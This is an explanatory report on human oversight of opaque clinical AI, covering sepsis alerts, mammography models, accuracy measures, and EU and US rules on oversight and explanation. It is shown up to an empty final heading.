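# Human Oversight of Opaque Clinical AI and Its Conflict with Accuracy

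## What do opacity, accuracy and human oversight mean in clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that uses data to estimate something about a patient, such as whether a mammogram shows a tumour or how likely the patient is to have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Most of it is clinical decision support, which gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient but leaves the decision to them. Much of it is also opaque, meaning that its users, and often its developers, cannot trace how it gets from input to output. Laws, professional bodies and ethics documents call for human oversight of such systems, meaning an arrangement that lets a person monitor, question, reject or stop them. Some of these systems match or beat clinicians on the tasks researchers have tested, and a person overseeing them may reject correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

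Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a disagreement over an AI alert in an emergency department in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman had just arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert. The charge nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her kidneys were failing and so much fluid could back up into her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid. In the version in Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the physician ordered a slow infusion.

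The story rests on Hart's own account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Hart rejected the treatment that the protocol tied to the sepsis alert, but the alert itself may well have been correct. Scientific American does not report whether the woman had sepsis.

Two breast screening studies point the other way. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* covers 46 cancers found between two screening rounds, after radiologists had cleared the women. An AI model gave 17 of the 46 its highest risk score on the screening images and another 19 a low score. Because the sample includes only cancers, it cannot show how many healthy women the model would have flagged. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* is a bigger problem for the idea that clinicians can check an AI's output. It examines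 images taken four years before a cancer diagnosis. One model marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of them, and radiologists who reviewed those 26 classed 23 as negative or as showing only a minimal, non-specific sign. They also classed every image with a wrongly placed mark as negative, so most of the correct marks looked much like the wrong ones to them.

The clinician may make the decision even though the model may be right more often, and there may be no way to tell at the time which of them is right about a particular patient.

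### Opaque and interpretable models

"Opaque" can mean several things. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) adopts Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity in deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most image-reading systems. A model has inference opacity when experts who inspect it cannot say why a given input leads to a given output, such as why one photograph of a skin lesion was classified as malignant and another as benign. It has training opacity when they cannot say how the training data produced the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Size alone is enough to cause inference opacity, since nobody can hold millions of parameters in mind at once. Training opacity arises because the learning process is highly sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the examples.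 Clinicians at the bedside face inference opacity, while training opacity is more of a problem for an auditor who wants to know why a model does badly on some group of patients.

Complexity causes both, but a model can also be opaque because a company keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a released offender will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts equally well. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* suggests that better regulation can reduce secrecy and that education can help readers who lack technical training. Neither does much about complexity, because a doctor still couldn't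 understand a model with ten million parameters if the company published them all.

Opacity can hide ordinary mistakes. Many American hospitals adopted a proprietary sepsis model from Epic, a supplier of health-record software, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than advertised. Epic replies that clinical studies found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better. Hackstadt's *Beyond Explainability*, a student essay for an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, cites a 2021 investigation which found that the model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test. Its alerts were therefore partly based on clinicians' own suspicions and did not give doctors a fully independent second opinion.

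An interpretable model avoids the difficulty because its designers restrict it to a form that a person can read in full, such as a short list of if-then rules or a points score. Rudin declines to give one definition, since what counts as readable depends on the field. For data that fit in a table, she favours models with few variables because people can handle only about seven items at once. Readers can also see what an interpretable model leaves out. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is. With a readable sepsis score, a nurse in Hart's position could check in seconds whether it included kidney failure.

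The other approach keeps the opaque model and uses a second method to produce an account of its outputs afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. Some of these methods describe a model's behaviour in general, and others describe a single output. A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the areas of an image that most influenced the result. SHAP is a method for single predictions. It takes the difference between a patient's prediction and an average one and divides it among the input features, such as heart rate and temperature.

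Rudin objects to these explanations because one that reproduced the model perfectly would be the model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation of a truly opaque model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions can reach them from different features. Saliency maps also show only which part of an image influenced the model, not how the model used it. In Rudin's example, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in a photograph of a dog look essentially the same.

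The argument shows that post hoc explanations are imperfect, but not that they are useless. Hatherley and colleagues concede that such explanations only approximate the model, but reply that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either. A separate dispute is whether a clinician needs an explanation at all if the model has a good enough record of accuracy.

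Rudin also denies that opacity generally makes models more accurate. She finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in image analysis, though she thinks designers can make even those models somewhat interpretable. Hatherley and colleagues note that transparent models have sometimes fallen short on complex tasks. The conflict between oversight and accuracy is therefore probably hardest to avoid in image analysis. For a risk score built from laboratory values, a hospital should first check whether an interpretable model performs just as well.

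### What an accuracy figure contains

Suppose a model screens 10,000 patients for a disease that 1% of them have. Its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears, is 95%.

| | Sick | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 alarms, 90 are right, or about 15%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value, and it is how often a nurse who responds to an alarm will find a patient who is actually sick. It is low despite a specificity of 95% because there are so many healthy patients that the 5% who trigger false alarms outnumber the detected sick by more than five to one. The negative predictive value, the share of "no alarm" results that are right, is 99.9%. Overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 answers that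 are right, is about 95%. A model that always answers "healthy" would have an accuracy of 99% while missing every sick patient.

If the same model is used on a ward where 10% of the patients have the disease, it raises 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are right. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. That is one nurse's estimate, and his employer says that it tests its systems rigorously. Both could be true, because an alarm that is right half the time would be rather good for an uncommon condition.

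Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the score counts as an alarm. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* shows how this choice affects the results. When the researchers counted the top-scoring 3% of Norwegian screening examinations as positive, the system caught 81.5% of the cancers that radiologists had already found at screening. At 10% it caught 93% of them, but it also flagged some 70,000 more examinations. The 10% cut-off caught 38% of the cancers that surfaced between screenings. How many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer is a value judgment that the accuracy figures cannot settle.

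A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts match how often the disease occurs. For example, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk should turn out to have the disease. A model can rank patients in the right order and still estimate everyone's risk at double the true value, which misleads a clinician weighing that estimate against the dangers of a treatment.

All these figures need validation, which means testing the model on patients or data that the developers did not use to build it, and the test needs reliable correct answers to compare against. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and human staff extracted quality measures from hospital records. In nearly half of the discrepancies, the AI was correct and the human was wrong. The task was paperwork, not diagnosis,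 but any study that treats the human answer as the truth will count human mistakes as the model's errors.

A hospital can test a model locally through silent deployment, running it in the background, hiding its outputs from clinicians and comparing them with what happens to patients. Once staff act on the alerts, this comparison is harder to interpret, because a correct alert can lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event and makes the model look wrong. Silent deployment measures only the model's performance, so Poursoltan and colleagues would ideally use a randomised comparison to find out whether patients do better when clinicians see the model's output.

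### Oversight, authority and responsibility

In human-in-the-loop oversight, the closest form, a clinician approves each output before it takes effect. The standard example is an alert that a doctor assesses before treating anyone. In human-on-the-loop oversight, the system acts on routine cases by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. Poursoltan and colleagues give the example of a conversational system that handles routine calls to patients, with staff reviewing selected conversations. For the individual patient, this system is autonomous, because its output takes effect before any clinician has looked at the case. In human-in-command oversight, the most distant form, people decide whether and where to use a system, set its rules and audit the results. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's article in In Principle, traces these three labels to the EU's Ethics Guidelines.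 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses the terms participation, control and command, and adds that human participation in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable.

Definitions of a person "on the loop" differ on when that person steps in. In *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation*, the person intervenes when the system crosses a preset threshold or an anomaly appears. Poursoltan and colleagues also count review shortly after the action, which is adequate for a reminder call but too late to stop an injection. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, concentrates on real-time oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It regards this as potentially the most consequential kind because the operator can still act before the output takes effect.

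A clinician who is present in time may still not check the AI's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kathleen Mosier and coauthors, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, define it as letting automated cues replace a vigilant search for information. A high rate of agreement alone does not show automation bias, because a clinician who goes along with a model 98% of the time may be judging well or may be approving its outputs without checking them. A compliance guide for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, separates automation bias from confirmation bias, in which clinicians favour the AI's conclusion when it fits their first impression and dismiss it when it does not. Experiments have measured how far automation bias undermines clinicians' review.

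A different problem is that some clinicians follow alerts they doubt. *Nurses vs. AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, followed a sepsis alert whose reasons she could not see, and the blood test came back negative. "I just have to do it," she said. The hospital says its protocols recommend the test without requiring it, and that nurses face no discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breach standards of care, but Beebe did not think she could decline. Similarly, the EDPS says operators hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it later proves right.

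Decision authority is the power to make the final decision about a patient's care. It is distinct from reviewing an output and from answering for the result. In Henderson, Hart reviewed the output and objected, the charge nurse gave the order, and a physician made the final decision. If Hart had started the fluids and they had gone into the woman's lungs, he might have had to answer for the harm.

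Documents often conflate review, responsibility and authority. *Clinical AI in Radiology* says that keeping a human in the loop "ensures" that the radiologist remains responsible for the final interpretation, and that editing AI drafts preserves the radiologist's diagnostic authority. But a radiologist with a minute per scan and a manager who dislikes overrides reviews the AI's output and probably takes the blame for errors, while having little authority. AESIA argues that people at the provider and the user organisation must be able to monitor the system because they bear final responsibility for what it does. That is reasonable, though monitoring does not by itself give anyone the power to decide.

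*Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* is more careful, asking that clinicians have enough information to review a decision, a real opportunity to intervene, and the ability to suspend or reverse its effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* also divides responsibility, since an endoscopist cannot inspect the training data or detect a drift in the model's performance without help. It makes developers responsible for the stated use and for validating updates, hospitals for local evaluation and training, and clinicians for interpreting the output for the individual patient.

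Bedside clinicians lack some of the authority over how a clinical AI system is used. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) uses the term "unclaimed decision" for a consequential choice that nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying in public, such as where to set an alert's threshold or which patients to cover. Hart could refuse to hang the fluids, but his refusal did not change the threshold at which the alert fired or the protocol that turned it into an order.

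## What does European Union law require?

The European Union regulates human oversight of clinical AI mainly through the AI Act, a general law on AI systems that entered into force in August 2024. The Act divides duties between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it and in medicine is usually a hospital. The provider of a high-risk system must make oversight possible, and the hospital must find people to carry it out. Most AI medical devices will count as high-risk, but these duties only start to apply to them on 2 August 2028. A proposal now before the European Parliament could exempt devices from most of the Act before then.

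The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. It restricts fully automated decisions and gives patients some right to learn how such decisions are made.

### What the provider must build

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (current wording in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

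The provider then chooses oversight measures, which must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It can build measures into the product where technically feasible, such as a screen that hides the model's score until the radiologist has looked at the images. It can also identify measures in advance for the hospital to carry out, such as a second reading of certain scans. The provider may use either kind or both.

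Article 14 also lists what these arrangements have to achieve. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people to whom the hospital assigns oversight can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools and methods available;
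- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The power to disregard or override comes closest to decision authority. It applies in "any particular situation", including the case of a single patient, so a hospital could not meet this requirement by keeping only the power to switch the system off for everyone. The item on automation bias is much weaker because it requires only awareness, and a provider could probably meet it with a warning and some training material.

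Article 14 has no exemption for accurate systems. Article 15 requires accuracy separately, and a provider has to meet both requirements. A good accuracy record may still affect how much oversight is enough, because the oversight measures must match the risk, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. A provider with strong evidence of accuracy could therefore argue for lighter oversight, but would struggle to argue for none.

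### What the hospital learns and what it must do

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider does much of this through the instructions for use, which must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy it reached in testing, any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the oversight measures. The instructions must also cover performance for particular groups of patients "when appropriate".

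Interpreting an output is less demanding than explaining it. A radiologist who knows that one in twenty women with a certain score turned out to have cancer can interpret the score without knowing why a particular woman's scan received it. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which implies that some systems will have no such ability. The information goes to the hospital, and Article 13 does not entitle the patient to any of it.

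Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system according to the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must monitor how the system works and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the supervising authority.

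"Authority" and "support" would matter to someone like Melissa Beebe, the Californian nurse who followed a sepsis alert she doubted because she did not think she could refuse. A European hospital that named her as overseer would have to give her the power to refuse, and it would struggle to claim it had done so if nurses got into trouble for refusing.

But the hospital chooses the overseer. It could assign oversight of the sepsis alerts to a physician in a monitoring centre, and a bedside nurse would then have no power under the Act to refuse an alert. Article 26 also leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of outputs per overseer.

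### No general duty to review or explain each output

Nothing in Articles 14 and 26 obliges a clinician to review every output. Human-on-the-loop oversight, with a person monitoring routine cases, could satisfy both.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators did not write a confirmation rule for medicine, although they evidently knew how to write one.

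The instructions for use may still require a hospital to review every case. If a company sells a mammography model as an aid to a radiologist who reads each scan, the hospital cannot let the model read scans alone. The company's description of the intended purpose will probably affect everyday oversight more than Article 14 does.

An opaque model can also comply, since the Act does not require an explanation of each output. Its article on human oversight refers only to the interpretation tools "available" and requires what is "appropriate and proportionate". That wording is hard to reconcile with the stricter reading that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" without knowing the reasons for its outputs. No court has ruled on this question for medical devices, because the duties do not apply to them yet.

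### How a medical device becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and any system intended for one of them is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Medical devices usually qualify under Annex I, which lists existing product-safety laws. An AI system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if the product needs an independent assessment before it goes on sale.

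The annex includes the Medical Devices Regulation and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers laboratory tests. For devices, the independent assessor is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess them. The law firm Taylor Wessing says that the vast majority of AI devices, including diagnostic imaging and decision-support software, need assessment by a notified body and are therefore automatically high-risk. The main exceptions are certain devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, which manufacturers may certify themselves.

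A device that needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk even if it only advises a clinician who makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, but only for the uses in Annex III.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The most visible change is a set of later dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives as 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) for the uses in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) for AI in products under Section A of Annex I, which includes medical devices.

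Even after the new dates, a grace period in Article 111 generally exempts systems that were already on the market when the duties began, until their design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore still be using a scan reader in 2029 whose developer never had to design it for oversight under Article 14.

The Omnibus also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that only improves convenience or efficiency, or controls quality, no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This change might exempt a feature that schedules a scanner's maintenance, but not software that reads the scan, because that software is itself a medical device.

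A new provision, Article 2(13), could matter more. It requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements for products because the law on those products already gives equal or better protection. The Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15, which include the articles on transparency and oversight, but not Article 26, so the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers would remain. Limiting Article 14, the oversight article, would also be hard to justify for devices unless device law first added its own oversight requirement.

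### The dispute over medical devices

The Omnibus nearly went much further. Medical Device Network, a trade news site, reports that Parliament voted by a large majority on 26 March 2026 to move medical devices from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in Section B, and Articles 13, 14 and 26 are not among them.

Parliament's version covered all the product laws in Section A, including those on toys, lifts and machinery. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states' governments, recorded in April that there was no support for such a "radical change in the regulatory architecture". The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May. The manufacturers' association MedTech Europe says in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not. Medical devices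 remained subject to both the high-risk duties and device law. Parliament approved the final text in June.

MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, argues that device law already sets rigorous requirements for safety and performance, so a second set adds cost and complexity without raising the standard, and could delay patients' access to new technology. It wanted AI rules for devices, but within device law and with a single assessment. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* says that patients need assurance that clinical AI meets robust requirements throughout its life, and that Parliament's position would provide that assurance.

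The German Medical Association (2026) answers that device law has no concept of a deployer, and so no counterpart to the duties Article 26 gives hospitals. It also argues that physicians are responsible for the whole course of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate this task to AI, and that the law must therefore always guarantee human oversight.

The manufacturers' argument about duplication is strong where both laws require the same risk files and technical documents, though the AI Act has let them combine some of that paperwork since its original version. Their argument is weaker on human oversight, because device law has no equivalent duty. The physicians' association has an interest in physicians' authority, and its position paper offers no evidence that their oversight improves results, but its point about the missing deployer does not depend on whether it does.

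### The proposal to move devices to Section B

The side that lost could still succeed through a separate reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission had proposed on 16 December 2025. The reform would also move medical devices to Section B, which Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* calls a "disruptive shift". Calea Europeană's *Comisarul european pentru sănătate* reports that the health commissioner, Olivér Várhelyi, defended the proposal in October 2026 as a way to bring all the AI rules for devices into device law for clarity and coherence.

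Under the proposal, the Commission could set AI requirements for devices through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. In these acts, it would have to "take into account" the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The German Medical Association objects that this phrase would allow weaker rules, and wants the Commission to be obliged to include the requirements. The phrase also covers only the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, so the Commission would not have to consider the hospital's duties in Article 26.

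Governments seem more receptive this time. The Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report of 5 June, says that several delegations support limiting the AI Act for devices, although some want to add to the powers for setting AI rules. Delegations also questioned several of the Commission's proposed powers to amend requirements by delegated act. That support need not contradict the Council's refusal in April, since the proposal covers only devices and provides for replacement rules. The governments had not agreed a common position by June.

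Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, which relays the committee's press release, members want to remove AI requirements that overlap with device law and have the Commission write tailored ones. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. That answers part of the physicians' objection, though much depends on whether the rules give overseers any authority. The TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. It represents German testing organisations and so has an interest in more testing.

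The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council can then begin. Devices therefore remain in Section A for now. If the reform takes effect before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical AI. If the exemption comes before the replacement rules, neither set of rules will apply in the meantime. The German Medical Association therefore wants the exemption and the replacement rules to take effect together.

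### When a clinician merely signs

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treats this as a prohibition that holds whether or not anyone objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, a decision based on health data, as most clinical decisions are, requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards.

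None of these exceptions depends on accuracy, so a model that outperformed radiologists would need the same legal basis to decide alone as a less accurate model.

Many clinical AI outputs will not affect a patient enough for Article 22 to apply. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the European data protection authorities give decisions about access to health services as an example of decisions with a significant effect. Refusing a patient a transplant would probably qualify, but ordering one more blood test probably would not.

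A hospital cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a clinician sign the decision. Under the guidelines, human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a clinician routinely signs the model's output without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The same could be true if a protocol requires a nurse to give treatment whenever an alert fires.

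The Court went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores, had given a woman's score to a bank, which then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the decision was the bank's. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

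The Court's reasoning could extend to a risk score that a clinician almost always follows. The score would then be the decision, even if the clinician signed it off. There are two reasons for caution. The Court was worried that neither SCHUFA nor the bank would be responsible because they were separate organisations, whereas a hospital often runs the model and makes the decision itself. A clinician may also agree with a model after examining the patient independently, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that the clinician drew strongly on the score. Settling that would require evidence of how the clinician worked, such as whether they looked at the scan before seeing the score and whether they ever departed from the score.

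The Commission's wider digital package would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the Council has agreed on its negotiating position on the GDPR changes, but talks cannot begin until Parliament agrees on its own.

### How a human decision can cost the patient an explanation

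A person subject to a solely automated decision under Article 22 can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that saying how far different data would have changed the result might help. For an opaque clinical model, that would be a post hoc explanation and would have the same weaknesses as other such explanations.

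If a clinician actually considers the model's output and makes the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the patient loses the guaranteed right to information about the model's logic. The model may still be just as influential and opaque. Human involvement protects the patient from a decision by machine alone but weakens the patient's claim to know how the machine contributed.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person who suffers an adverse and significant decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if the decision was not solely automated. But it covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it does not fill the gap for a device that is high-risk only because it needs assessment by a notified body.

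Two other protections are also limited to the uses listed in Annex III. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and Article 27 requires many deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Some Annex III uses are medical, including emergency patient triage and public authorities' assessments of who is eligible for healthcare services.

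| Situation | Guaranteed GDPR right to information about the logic | AI Act right to an explanation | AI Act duty to tell the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic device outside Annex III, significant decision solely automated | Yes | No | No |
| Diagnostic device outside Annex III, clinician decides | No | No | No |
| Emergency triage system in Annex III, clinician decides | No | Yes, for adverse and significant decisions | Yes |

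The middle row describes most clinical AI today. Patients in this row can still ask for their own data, and national law on consent and medical records may require the clinician to give reasons for a diagnosis or treatment. The clinician can then explain the decision as a whole, but may be unable to say why the model produced its score.

Some triage software will be both a medical device and an Annex III system. Article 86 would probably still apply to it, because that article depends on the listing in Annex III. A patient whom such software ranks as less urgent could therefore have a stronger right to an explanation than a patient whose cancer a diagnostic model missed.

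## What does United States law require?

The United States has no general AI law comparable to the EU's AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much clinical AI as medical devices, but Congress has exempted some software whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. The states license clinicians and regulate hospitals and much health insurance, and several have passed laws governing AI's role in decisions about care. A California hospital that runs a sepsis alert therefore has to consider federal law on the software and state law on how its staff use it.

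### The federal exemption

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the main statute on drugs and devices. The agency's current reading of the section is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. Software is exempt only if its maker intends it to meet all four of these criteria:

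1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
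4. It enables those professionals to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

Software that analyzes images fails the first criterion. A mammography model is therefore a device even if a radiologist can follow every step of it, and so is software that assesses a photograph of a mole. FDA also distinguishes single measurements from series. One blood glucose result counts as medical information, but the readings from a continuous monitor count as a pattern, as do hourly pulse and oxygen readings.

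The fourth criterion therefore matters mainly for software that uses data from the medical record, such as diagnoses, laboratory results or a radiologist's written report. Rudin found that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones on structured data of this kind, so a developer who wants the exemption may well be able to build a readable model.

### What a clinician must be able to review

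Congress did not specify how much of the basis a clinician has to see. FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs, how staff should obtain them and why they are relevant;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of clinical studies;
- information about the particular patient, including any missing or unexpected data, that helps the clinician judge the recommendation.

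A developer should give adequate background on its sources "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary". The developer may, however, find another way to make independent review possible.

In one of FDA's examples, software that uses a woman's medical record and latest mammography report to list follow-up options fails the fourth criterion. The developer does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives no details on whether the validation data were independent of the development data, and does not show which key variables influenced a recommendation. The software fails even though it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the decision is not urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the evidence. Software that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it identifies the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's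 details match their criteria, and flags missing information.

The key variables matter because a model can be accurate and still give dangerous advice. In *AB 1979* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes how a hospital trained models on data from 15,000 pneumonia patients to find those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. Asthmatics in the data died less often, but only because hospitals gave them extra care. A doctor who saw only the low risk score might send an asthmatic patient home, but one who could see that asthma had lowered the score would probably notice the mistake.

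It is unclear whether an opaque model can ever meet the fourth criterion. FDA includes "AI/ML techniques" among the general methods a developer might describe, so machine learning does not seem to disqualify software. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that FDA otherwise says almost nothing about AI in the guidance. A developer could use a post hoc method such as SHAP to show the key variables, but FDA has not said whether such an approximation counts as the basis for a recommendation.

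FDA also wants recommendations to come from "well-understood and accepted sources". In one example, a tool that predicts cardiovascular risk becomes subject to regulation when it adds genetic data with no established relevance. The more a model's accuracy depends on patterns medicine does not yet recognise, the harder it will be for its maker to claim the exemption.

### What changed in January 2026

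The FDA published the guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented it as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington finds that much of the policy stayed the same.

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options, so software that recommended one drug was a device even when only one drug was suitable. FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. It has not defined "clinically appropriate". FDA still holds that a specific directive fails the third criterion, and it could start enforcing the rules again without any change in the law. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), another law firm's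 commentary, therefore overstates the change when it concludes that this software can now count as exempt.

A single recommendation may be easier to accept without thinking than a list, because the clinician has to choose from a list. But adding unsuitable drugs to a list would not help anyone judge the right one.

FDA has kept its position on urgent decisions but now bases it mainly on the fourth criterion. It reasons that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device, even if it uses a short scoring rule that anyone could read. Adam Hart challenged the sepsis alert in Henderson, but he relied on a catheter he could see on the patient rather than a review of the software.

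FDA has not said how urgent a decision must be to count as time-critical, but its examples give some idea. They also show how a small change can bring software back under regulation.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that | FDA regulates similar software that | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
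| recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms and history | also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Signal analysis |
| summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | also analyses the image to produce the findings | Image analysis |

FDA's rule on urgency reflects its concern about automation bias. FDA says this bias can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because nothing prompted them (an error of omission), and that urgency makes it worse. Cooley objects that FDA cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute and that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work. The criticism of the citation is fair, and FDA could have cited newer experiments with clinicians. But doctors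 used to deciding quickly may still be unable to check a model quickly.

### Opacity as a burden of proof

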